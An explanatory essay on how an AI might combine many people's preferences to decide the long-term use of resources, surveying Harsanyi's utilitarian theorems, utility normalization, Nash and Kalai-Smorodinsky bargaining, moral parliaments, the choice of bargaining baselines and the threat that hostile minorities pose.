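*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an intuitive proof for two people who share out fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. We want to know how good it is for society if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry, on a scale where both getting coconuts is worth 0 and both getting bananas is worth 1.

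In one coin toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Either toss gives Ann a 50% chance of an apple and Bob a 50% chance of a strawberry, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and society must be too. The value of giving both people their fruit must therefore equal the value of giving only Ann hers plus the value of giving only Bob his.

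If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann has anything at stake, so society has to follow her preferences. If she gives an apple a utility of 0.6, society must value her getting an apple at 0.6 times the value of her getting a banana. Ann's weight is the value society places on her getting a banana while Bob gets a coconut, and Bob's weight is the value it places on the reverse.

Society has to set these weights by judging how good it is for Ann to get her best outcome while Bob gets his worst, because the theorem does not determine them. Weights of 0.5 each satisfy all the axioms, and so do 0.99 for Ann and 0.01 for Bob. The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob, whereas the hundred people in the galaxies example all share one outcome. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem holds without this assumption, but several sets of weights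 may then fit the same ranking.

Someone who cares about equality could reject the step with the coins, because the first toss always treats Ann and Bob alike, while the second always leaves one of them with a coconut. Some philosophers therefore think society must respect unanimous preferences between outcomes that are sure to happen, but need not respect them between lotteries.

The economist Amartya Sen questioned what Harsanyi's theorem has to do with well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with ten units and another with none have about 3.2. Adding utilities favours the equal split, although total well-being is the same. It would therefore give priority to people who are worse off, whereas utilitarians mean to maximize total well-being. *The Utilitarian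 Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) replies to Sen by starting from a separate sum of utilities for outcomes without risk. It proves that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted version of that sum. This result makes the theorem more relevant to utilitarianism, but the weights can still differ from person to person.

The theorem also applies only to people who obey the axioms, and many people don't. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) describes two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, whose winnings depend on which of 100 tickets comes up.

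| | Tickets 1 to 89 | Tickets 90 to 99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
| Gamble F | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

Gamble F gives Afryea $1 million for certain, which many people would prefer to E's larger average prize with a 1% risk of nothing. It gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million, which many would prefer to E's 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences are common, although holding both violates expected utility theory. If Afryea and Beom-seok share them, each prefers F. Yet for every ticket, the two gambles pay the same amounts and differ at most in who gets which amount.

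A procedure that adds up the results for each ticket will rank E and F equally. One that adds up each person's valuation of the gamble will choose F. Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk favours the second method, but that method fails when some people would exist only under some outcomes, because those people have no valuation of the gamble as a whole. A gamble that might fill the galaxies with new minds would create this problem.

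### Choosing a common scale

Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person has to act as if comparisons between people's utilities made sense, even without enough facts to compare them objectively. A procedure that adds utilities also has to treat them as comparable, despite the same lack of facts. Its designers can look for a real common unit or adopt a convention that seems fair.

Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparing utility between people by using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. If each such increase counts as one unit for everybody, we can add them up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that a person who notices finer differences would then count as gaining more from the same improvement in income. The unit also measures only happiness, so it is little help when people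 care about galaxies they will never see.

The usual convention is to give everyone's utilities the same range:

(u − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Everyone's best option then scores 1 and their worst scores 0, as in the galaxies table, so that nobody's whole range of preferences counts for more than anyone else's. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that this scaling fails to give people an equal say because it ignores everything between the two extremes.

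Suppose people rate ten possible uses of the galaxies. Vera gives five of them 1 and the other five 0. Omar gives one use 1, another 0 and the other eight 0.5. The procedure then has to choose between two of the ten uses, picked at random. Vera's scores differ by a full point in 25 of the 45 pairs. Omar's differ by a full point in only one pair, and he is indifferent in 28. Vera will therefore sway far more decisions than Omar.

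Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mostly discuss a related problem, in which one person is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to treat each theory fairly. In their example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. The worst possible outcome under her utilitarianism is ten billion lives of agony. Equal range makes a single lie as bad under the ban as that outcome is under utilitarianism, so by this method Sophie should refuse to lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

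Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, a standard measure of how spread out the scores are. The formula is

(u − m) / s,

where m is the person's average score and s is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Vera's standard deviation is 0.5 and Omar's is about 0.22, so this method stretches Omar's scores about 2.2 times as much as Vera's. They develop two ways to make the idea of an equal say precise, and equal variance is the only method they can derive from reasonable assumptions under both. With only the three original uses of the galaxies, the groups' standard deviations are nearly identical, so B still wins.

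Equal variance depends heavily on which options are listed. Suppose someone is content with 99 of 100 options and objects to the last one. The gap between their two scores is about ten standard deviations, so their objection carries great weight. If the designers split that option into 50 slightly different versions, the gap falls to about 2.1, so the same objection counts for about a fifth as much.

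Rescaling everyone's utilities for each decision brings back the majority cycle among A, B and C. When only two options are available, equal range gives each person's preferred option a 1 and the other a 0, so the totals are vote counts and lose the information about how strongly people feel. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any method of this type can produce cycles. They would instead set the scale once, across all the options that might ever come up, weighting each option by how likely it seemed beforehand. That avoids the cycles, but nobody has a list of those options for the long-term future, and people would disagree about the likelihoods.

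Another objection to every method that gives people equal scales is that some people may have more at stake. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of Kate, whose well-being depends far more on the flavour of her ice cream than John's does. If flavours are the only options, equal range treats their stakes as the same. A defender can answer that equal scales are a way to be fair and need not measure anything. On this view, a person with extraordinarily strong preferences (a "utility monster") should not get to decide everything just because those preferences are so strong. This defence is reasonable, but anyone who uses it must give up the claim that the sum shows which option people care about most.

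The procedure also depends on people reporting their utilities honestly. If ten members of group 1 report a utility of 0 for B instead of their true 0.5, B's total falls to 52.5 and their favourite, A, wins with 53. Nash's bargaining solution at least needs no common scale, though it needs a baseline.

### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi had another way to compare people. He asked what a rational and sympathetic observer would choose with an equal chance of being anyone affected, including having that person's tastes. If v(x, i) is how highly the observer rates being person i in outcome x, the observer ranks outcomes by the average

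(v(x, 1) + v(x, 2) + … + v(x, n)) / n.

This requires what philosophers call extended preferences, which compare being one person in one situation with being a different person in a different situation. For example, the observer might prefer being a member of group 1 when the galaxies stay wild to being a member of group 3 when people fill them with human culture. Such preferences would determine k, the missing multiplier for group 3. The method is appealing because it treats everyone impartially while allowing that some people have more at stake than others.

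Harsanyi believed that everyone's extended preferences would agree. Greaves and Lederman examine the case where they don't. Members of group 1 may think that losing the wild galaxies would be a mild disappointment to anybody, while members of group 3 think it would be a terrible loss. The procedure then needs a rule to combine people's extended preferences before it can combine their ordinary ones.

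One candidate is the Unanimity Rule that Adler derived for moral advisers, which ranks one life above another only if everyone agrees that it is better. If even one person in a medium-sized country thinks education is bad for people, the rule can't rank a life with more education above an otherwise identical life with less. People would disagree about almost every pair of lives, so the rule could compare hardly any of them.

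Greaves and Lederman prove that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose a rule respects unanimous preferences, treats people alike, and meets Arrow's independence condition. Suppose also that if it ranks one life above a second and the second above a third, it ranks the first above the third. If people's preferences could vary widely, such a rule gives every person a veto, so one life can't count as better than another if even one person strictly prefers the other. They call such a rule "spineless".

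They think the most promising solution is to give up independence, as the Borda count does. But the Borda count relies on an option's position in each person's ranking, and if positions can justify comparisons, the designers could have used people's ordinary rankings from the start. Greaves and Lederman suggest exploring variants of the Kemeny-Young rule, which picks the collective ranking that conflicts least with individual rankings, counted pair by pair. The existing rule uses only the order of preferences, so a variant would also have to account for their strength. Greaves and Lederman also think the extended-preferences approach fails for other reasons. Extended preferences help explain what a comparison between people means, but they don't yet provide a scale that a procedure could use.

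### Wants without limit

The choice of scale matters most when some people's wants level off and other people's keep growing. Suppose Tom and Lena divide 1,000 galaxies. Tom's utility is the square root of the number he gets, so each extra galaxy matters less to him than the one before. Lena's utility is the number she gets. On this scale, each person's first galaxy is worth one unit.

The sum is highest when Tom gets a quarter of one galaxy and Lena gets the other 999.75. Giving Tom any more would add less to his utility than it would take from hers. If they had a million galaxies to divide, Tom would still get only a quarter of one.

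If we instead give them equal ranges, so that having all 1,000 galaxies is worth one unit to each, the sum is highest when Tom gets 250 and Lena gets 750. Their preferences haven't changed, but Tom's share is a thousand times larger than before. Equal ranges still give Lena more, and the formula stops working if neither her wants nor the number of galaxies has an upper limit.

Moral theories can dominate in a similar way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare a theory that values total well-being with one that values average well-being. If we set their stakes equal in a world with one inhabitant, the total theory has far more at stake in a world of billions and determines almost every decision about population. If we set them equal in a world of 10^100 people instead, the average theory determines almost everything.

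They also describe a nearly absolute ban on lying, which allows a lie only if it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. On the most natural scale, a person who gives this view a 0.0001% chance of being right should almost never lie, even to save billions of people. Similarly, if one person in a million worldwide held such a view, and the procedure took their utilities at face value, those 8,200 people would outweigh everyone else. A procedure that adds utilities therefore needs to limit how much one person can count, and that limit determines how much someone like Lena gets.

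### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

People who want different things may still favour the same option because they also disagree about what it will do. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Everyone in the country wants the bridge. Some want to be rid of the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while the rest cherish that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience.

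Suppose the two camps are the same size and each is 80% sure of its own prediction. Each assigns a utility of 1 to the result it wants, 0 to the result it dreads, and 0.5 to having no bridge. Both camps expect 0.8 from the bridge, so building it looks better to both. Once it is built, one camp gets 1 and the other gets 0, which is the same total as with no bridge.

Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that it gives an impartial observer no reason to build the bridge, because people share the preference for contradictory reasons. It gives no reason against building the bridge either. The obituary article *Philippe Mongin* illustrates this with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

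Harsanyi's theorem does not extend to people who differ in both their beliefs and their values. Mongin proved in 1995 that a society of such people can't obey the axioms of expected utility and respect every unanimous preference, unless it adopts one person's probabilities or one person's utilities as its own. He considers having society follow unanimous preferences only where people also agree about the probabilities and about which results are better. This removes the contradiction, but people who agree about the probabilities can still all be wrong about them.

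His example is an urn with many black balls and very few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, then say whether they think the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who draws a black ball expects the total to be zero, which is even. Someone who draws a white ball expects the other person to have drawn black, which would make the total one. If both say "probably odd", an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two and both are wrong. If they heard each other's answers, they would change their minds. A procedure should therefore let people share what they know before it adds up what they expect.

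Some disagreements will persist however much information people share. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what policy two people who disagree in this way should give a machine that acts for both of them. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Each knows what the other believes, and neither will change their mind.

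If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet. Critch proves that if a robot gives Alice's and Bob's utilities fixed weights, at least one of them always expects less than 27.

More generally, suppose a policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for someone and worse for no one, as each person judges it beforehand. The policy must then evaluate each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's starting weight by the probability they gave to what the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. After ten independent observations that each favour her by the same ratio, it would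 be about 3.5 billion times his.

Over a long future, this would move nearly all influence to the people whose predictions came true. A religious minority that expected a prophecy to come true by a certain date would lose its say if it didn't, even over matters unrelated to the prophecy. Critch can reply that its members accepted this when they expected to win, but their agreement is spurious in Mongin's sense. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are comparable, the bet always yields a total of 30, whereas sharing yields 40.

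Mongin's objection is stronger for a lasting decision, because the losers have no later chance to recover. If people share the same beliefs, Critch's weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula applies again, so a procedure could keep the weights from shifting by using one set of probabilities for everyone. That would overrule some people's beliefs, and observation may never settle some of the relevant questions, such as whether new artificial minds would really be happy. Critch's condition also leaves the starting weights open, since serving only Alice and ignoring Bob is Pareto optimal too.

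### Is the sum fair to a minority?

Adding utilities can protect a minority that majority rule would ignore. In the galaxies example, Group 3 has only 20 members, but it gets the outcome it prefers once its utilities count more than twice as much as everyone else's.

A further argument comes from Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being any of the hundred people. On the original scale, the observer would expect 0.575 from B, 0.53 from A and 0.41 from C, and so would choose B and accept a 20% risk of ending up in group 3. Nobody could complain that the choice favoured a group the observer already belonged to.

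But the actual members of group 3 know who they are, and they get nothing from B. A sum doesn't depend on how gains and losses are distributed among people. If 8.2 billion people each gained a thousandth of a unit, their gains would outweigh the losses of nearly 8.2 million others who each fell from their best outcome to their worst. A sum also counts hostile preferences, such as a wish to see the minority lose, unless the procedure excludes them.

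Giving extra weight to people who are badly off would not necessarily help group 3. If we add the square roots of the utilities, B still wins, with about 67 against 58 for A and 47 for C. Every option leaves some group with nothing, and B leaves the fewest people in that position. Defenders of the sum can fairly say that group 3's complaint is partly about the available options.

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. If two people have equal claims to something only one can have, the total is the same whether society gives the thing to one of them outright or tosses a coin for it. Most people think the coin toss is fairer, because it gives both a chance. Harsanyi's axioms rule out this preference, because under them a lottery's value depends only on the outcomes it might produce.

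The case for the sum is therefore strongest when people accept the scale before they know whom it favours. In the galaxies example they can't, because anyone can calculate that a multiplier of 1.5 for group 3 leads to human culture and one of 2.5 leads to wild galaxies. People debating the scale would really be debating what to do with the galaxies.

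## Computing a bargain that nobody conducts

Two people can strike a deal without settling which of them cares more, so bargaining avoids the argument over scales. Billions of people can't bargain this way, but a computer that knew their preferences could calculate the deal they would reach and carry it out. The deal wouldn't need anyone's agreement, so a stubborn person couldn't block it.

The calculation needs a rule for choosing among the many deals that would leave everyone better off. It also needs a baseline from which to measure the gains, and most of the difficulties come from the baseline.

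### Nash's formula

Nash listed conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the conditions in modern form:

- Pareto optimality: no other available deal would be better for someone and worse for nobody.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they end up equally well off.
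- Scale invariance: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

Nash's last condition shares its name with one of Arrow's, but it concerns options being removed, while Arrow's concerns people changing their rankings.

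The rule is to choose the deal with the highest product of gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

where each u is a person's utility from the deal and each d is that person's utility from the baseline. Deals that leave anyone below the baseline don't qualify. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. The best swap gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill also handed over a box, he would gain 8 and Jack 6, for a product of only 48.

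To prove this for two people, we use the fact that scales are arbitrary to set both baselines at 0 and choose units in which the deal with the highest product of utilities gives each person 1. No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that deal and the first deal otherwise would have a product above 1. If every pair of utilities adding up to 2 or less were available, the two positions would be interchangeable, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would require the deal that gives each person 1. The deals actually available are all among these pairs and include that deal, so independence requires the same choice from them.

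*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) also derives a solution from a model of the negotiation. Nash meant his theory to describe what rational people of equal bargaining skill would agree to. A value-setting procedure would use his formula to recommend an outcome, as an arbitrator does, and this use needs a different defence. People often accept a deal because their alternative is bad, so their acceptance doesn't make the deal fair.

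Multiplying can give very different results from adding. On their original scale, the highest sum gave almost all of the 1,000 galaxies to Lena, whose wants keep growing, and almost none to Tom, whose wants level off. If neither would get any galaxies without a deal, the Nash formula gives Tom a third of them, about 333, and it would still give him a third if there were a million.

Tom still gets less than half, because a person whose wants level off has more reason to fear ending up with nothing. Kıbrıs notes that, in general, each party does better under this rule when the other is more averse to risk. This describes bargaining realistically, but it is hard to see why cautious people should have less influence over the long-term future.

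### A compromise for the galaxies

Suppose someone proposes option D, which divides the galaxies among all three uses. Group 1 values it at 0.7, group 2 at 0.75 and group 3 at 0.7. Nobody ranks D first, but it beats new minds (A) by 55 votes to 45, human culture (B) by 65 to 35 and wild galaxies (C) by 80 to 20, so it ends the majority cycle. It also has the highest total utility, 71.75 against 57.5 for B.

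The Nash formula needs a baseline. One candidate is the random-dictator baseline, which has the same chances as drawing one ballot at random: 45% for A, 35% for B and 20% for C. Its expected value is 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.625 for group 1, and the same calculation gives 0.47 for group 2 and 0.38 for group 3. All three groups would prefer D to this baseline.

With one factor for each person, the product is

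(u₁ − 0.625)⁴⁵ × (u₂ − 0.47)³⁵ × (u₃ − 0.38)²⁰.

If the procedure may use lotteries, the highest product comes from about a 92% chance of D and an 8% chance of A. Group 1 gets this chance of A, its favourite, because the baseline already gives it a lot, so D alone would raise its utility by only 0.075. If the baseline were zero for everyone, the solution would be D alone.

Rescaling a group's utilities changes neither answer. Multiplying group 3's utilities by five made C win when the procedure added everyone's utilities, but here it multiplies every deal's product by 5²⁰, so the same deal still has the highest product.

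The formula also protects people in a way that a sum does not. When there were only three options, B had the highest sum, but it gives group 1 less than the random-dictator baseline and group 3 nothing. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of cooperation between agents who can't communicate, likewise objects that adding up utilities after putting them on a standard scale may leave some participants worse off than with no compromise.

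In the online discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, contributors disagreed about whether the groups' sizes should count twice, since they already affect the random-dictator baseline. Using one factor per group instead of one per person lowers the chance of A from 8% to about 2%, so the choice makes little difference in this example.

Multiplication causes a more serious problem in large populations. If one person gains nothing from any option, that person's factor is zero for every option, and so is the product. Greaves points out in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that the formula gives almost no guidance when one party is completely indifferent. A procedure could leave indifferent people out of the product, but it couldn't fairly leave out people who already get their favourite outcome from the baseline, because any change would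 make them worse off.

The formula also works badly when used to settle questions one at a time. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies it to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, treating the theories as the bargainers. In one example, Jenny thinks utilitarianism and common-sense morality are equally likely to be right. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The choice about money matters most under utilitarianism, while not killing matters most under common-sense morality.

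If Jenny applies the formula to each question separately, she tosses a coin both times, and the expected value is 0 under each theory. If she applies it to both questions together, she lets two die and funds the work on extinction, which has a value of 9 under each theory. A procedure should therefore combine as many questions as it can, although combining all of them means comparing complete futures.

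### Equal fractions instead of the highest product

Economists have disputed Nash's independence condition more than any of his others. Suppose Noor and Sam each have a favourite option worth 1 to them and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.75 to both. With a baseline of zero, the Nash formula picks the compromise. Then a new option appears that is worth 1 to Noor and 0.7 to Sam. The product of their values is higher, so the formula switches to the new option and Sam loses 0.05. Sam loses even though, for any given amount Noor gets, the most Sam could get is at least as high as before.

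Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule for two people. As *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains, it drops independence and instead requires monotonicity, which rules out losses like Sam's. The rule gives each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂),

where m is the most that a person could get from a deal the other would still accept. Among deals with equal fractions, it takes the best. Noor and Sam would each get about 0.77, from a lottery between the new option and Sam's favourite. Tom would get 382 galaxies and Lena 618, which gives each of them 61.8% of the utility of having all 1,000.

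This solution doesn't need a common scale either, but it depends on the best outcome each person could hope for, even if nobody would ever choose that outcome. Anyone who controlled the list of options could therefore change the result by adding or removing people's favourites. The case for the solution is also weaker in large groups. *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) notes that Kalai and Smorodinsky's conditions single out their rule only when there are two parties. It also notes that the result depends strongly on the baseline.

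### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested another way to imagine the bargain. Someone unsure about ethics pictures a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain and then vote. A person who gives egoism a 90% chance and utilitarianism 10% would live mostly for themselves but might donate part of their income to reducing existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede other issues to win that one.

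Under ordinary majority voting, 51% of the delegates could ignore the rest. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote. They don't know in advance that the parliament will simply take the option with the most votes.

Newberry and Ord (2021) worked this out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their example, Kira is choosing dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pork pie, 30 care about vertebrates and want linguine with clams, 10 care about all animals and want lentil curry, and 20 object only to pork. Only 30 delegates consider the curry permissible, while 50 accept the linguine. But no delegate strongly objects to the curry, and many strongly object to the other dishes. If every vote for a dish gives it some chance of winning, each group has a reason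 to bargain for fewer votes for the dishes it strongly objects to, so Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on curry.

In the galaxies example, delegates who made no deal would each vote for their own group's favourite. The chances would then be those of the random-dictator baseline, and every group would do better if all hundred delegates voted for D. The deal would have to be binding, because if the other 55 delegates kept to it, group 1's delegates could switch to A and get a lottery worth 0.835 to them instead of the 0.7 they get from D.

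Newberry and Ord admit that real delegates would eventually notice that the lottery was pretend, but they can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do. The designers of a public procedure could program its delegates to bargain as though a lottery would follow, but the people they represent would know that there was no lottery. A majority might then ask why its delegates were making concessions to avoid a risk that didn't exist.

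Arbital suggests the parliament as a way to combine people's extrapolated preferences. A parliament could also represent a single person. One contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes a proposal to simulate several versions of someone, each having reflected in a different way, and let them trade and vote. This would avoid having to pick one correct method of reflection, but someone would still have to choose which versions get seats.

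A simpler rule chooses the option that the largest share of people would prefer to the random-dictator lottery, in which a randomly drawn person decides. In the galaxies example, 65 people prefer A to the lottery, 35 prefer B, 55 prefer C and all 100 prefer D, so the rule chooses D. The rule needs only each person's favourite and a list of the options they would prefer to the lottery, which might be easier to guess than utilities for future people or other species.

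Its weakness is that it counts narrow approvals in full. Without D, A would win, but only because group 3 values A at 0.4 and the lottery at 0.38. If group 3 valued A at 0.35, the lottery would be worth slightly more to it than A. A's support would then drop from 65 to 45, and C would win.

### A minority that wants to do harm

The moral parliament, which is meant to protect minorities, can also give a hostile minority enormous power. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a tiny group of fanatics who consider everyone else heretics and want an AI to hurt those heretics as much as possible. The fanatics sincerely believe that heretics deserve this, so they aren't bluffing. Their delegates will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise unless the other delegates offer them something better. The others must act as if those few votes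 might win, so they will agree to a lesser punishment rather than risk the worst one.

Yudkowsky put simple numbers on the problem in a note added to Arbital's article in 2023. Suppose 1% of people want hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, the random-dictator baseline is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

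to the other 99%. They would be better off with nothing, so they would concede the entire future in return for a promise not to create hell.

Whether they would have to concede that much depends on what the 1% would accept instead. Suppose the fanatics also have harmless uses for the universe's resources, and everyone values a share of the resources in proportion to its size. The table shows the share the fanatics would get under the Nash formula with one factor per person. In the third column, the fanatics value having all the resources as much as they value hell. In the last column, they value having all the resources only a fiftieth as much as hell.

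| Baseline | Worth to the 99% | Fanatics' share if resources are as good as hell | Fanatics' share if resources are worth a fiftieth of hell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| A random person decides | −0.01 | 2% | 51% |
| Everyone gets their worst outcome | −100 | 100% | 100% |

Fanatics who are easy to buy off gain little from the random-dictator baseline. The danger, as in Cederborg's case, comes from people who want almost nothing except to harm others. If all the resources were worth less than a hundredth of hell to them, no share would be enough to buy them off, and any deal would have to include some actual punishment.

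The punishment could be extreme, because a capable AI could always devise something worse to compare it with. If the 1% could create a hell 10,100 times as bad as heaven is good, the baseline would be worth 0.99 − 101 = −100.01 to everyone else. They would then prefer a guarantee of the original hell, which is worth −100. A group of one in a million would have the same power as Yudkowsky's 1% if its hell were a million times as bad as heaven is good.

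Scale invariance makes this harder to notice. When the worst outcome is bad enough, the difference between heaven and a lesser hell is a tiny fraction of a person's utility range, so the negotiation treats that person as almost indifferent between them.

Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was more than enough reason not to start from the random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not competent to build the system. The objection depends on some hostile preferences surviving extrapolation, and fanatics might give theirs up if they were better informed. But even a tiny fraction of humanity is thousands of people, and Cederborg notes that the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture is common. A designer would need strong evidence to assume that nobody would still hold it after reflection.

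Removing the imagined lottery would not solve the problem, because any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg would instead give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI takes into account.

### What each baseline rewards

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that a party with little to gain from agreement has a stronger bargaining position, so the result depends heavily on the baseline. In the galaxies example, the choice of baseline can produce almost any outcome.

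| Baseline | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets their worst outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | D |
| A random person decides | 0.625 | 0.47 | 0.38 | About 92% D, 8% A |
| The galaxies stay wild | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | C |
| The largest group takes the galaxies | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | A |

A status quo baseline favours people who like things as they are, such as the 20 members of group 3, who could block any change. But it limits Yudkowsky's fanatics to 1% of the resources, because they can't create hell by refusing to agree.

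For a procedure run by a superintelligence, the status quo could mean the future that would follow if nobody built the AI. That baseline favours people who would do well without the AI, including many who are powerful today, and gives people who are now poor or oppressed a weak starting position. It also requires a prediction of that future, which people will dispute. If the future without the AI would probably be disastrous for everyone, almost any result would count as an improvement, so the baseline would protect nobody.

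A baseline made up of each person's worst outcome favors people whose worst outcome isn't very bad, even though it seems neutral. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who must choose which charity to fund and is unsure whether animals matter morally.

| Project | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
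| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Testing random chemicals on rats | −50 | 0 |

Nobody thinks the rat experiments are the best project. Suppose Abdullah gives both views equal weight. If he leaves the experiments out, the worst values are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease has the highest product, 5 × 9 = 45. If he includes them, the worst values are −50 and 0, and cash transfers win with 60 × 10 = 600 against 65 × 9 = 585. Adding a project that is terrible according to the view that counts animals therefore changes the choice to one that this view ranks lower.

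Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the worst outcome only among options that no other option beats for everyone. This excludes the rat experiments. It would not exclude hell, because the fanatics prefer hell to every other option. Yudkowsky's 1% would therefore still get everything with this baseline.

Equal shares are more promising when people can divide what is at stake. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a version of this baseline for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory is allotted a share of the person's resources in proportion to its probability, and without a deal that share goes to whatever the theory ranks highest. Jane gives equal weight to a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. Without a deal, half her money goes to a fertility charity and half to a contraception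 charity, and the two donations cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories, so under the Nash formula she spends everything on nets.

If each of the hundred people owned 1% of the galaxies, the bargain might begin with a division something like D. Equal shares seem fair, and they reward people with modest wants, who can trade most of their share for what they care about.

But equal shares don't stop people from using their share in ways that others hate. If the fanatics can turn 1% of the resources into 1% of a hell, and everyone else cares about suffering in proportion to how much of it there is, the baseline is again 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. To prevent this, ownership would have to exclude the right to use resources for cruelty. The bargain can't set that limit, because people need to know what they own before they start bargaining.

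Another candidate baseline is what would happen if everyone pursued their own aims without cooperating. This may be the most realistic option, but *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* shows that it can be unstable. Two parties may cooperate in ways that leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In some cases, every deal that improves on this baseline would give some smaller group a reason to break away and make its own deal.

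None of these baselines is neutral. For a lasting decision, the harm a bad baseline could cause matters more than small differences in how baselines divide the gains. This is a strong argument against the random-dictator and worst-outcome baselines, since both let people gain from outcomes that others dread. A status quo baseline at least gives nobody new power to cause harm, although it can give a contented minority a veto.

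### Threats

So far we have assumed that people cannot change the baseline. If they can, they have a reason to make it worse for others. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units and get nothing without a deal. The Nash formula gives each of them 50. Now Alice commits to an action that, if they fail to agree, will leave Bob with a loss of 40 units and her with a loss of 10. The baseline becomes −10 for Alice and −40 for Bob, and the formula gives Alice 65 and Bob 35, so that each gains 75 over the baseline. Alice gets 15 more units than before and Bob gets 15 fewer, even though she never carries out her threat.

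In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish threats from the trades they hope for. Both parties to a trade can agree that the arrangements that made it possible did not make the world worse. A threat makes the world worse in the victim's eyes whether or not the victim gives in. For example, suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over resources for purposes he thinks worthless, which would leave him worse off than if she had never existed.

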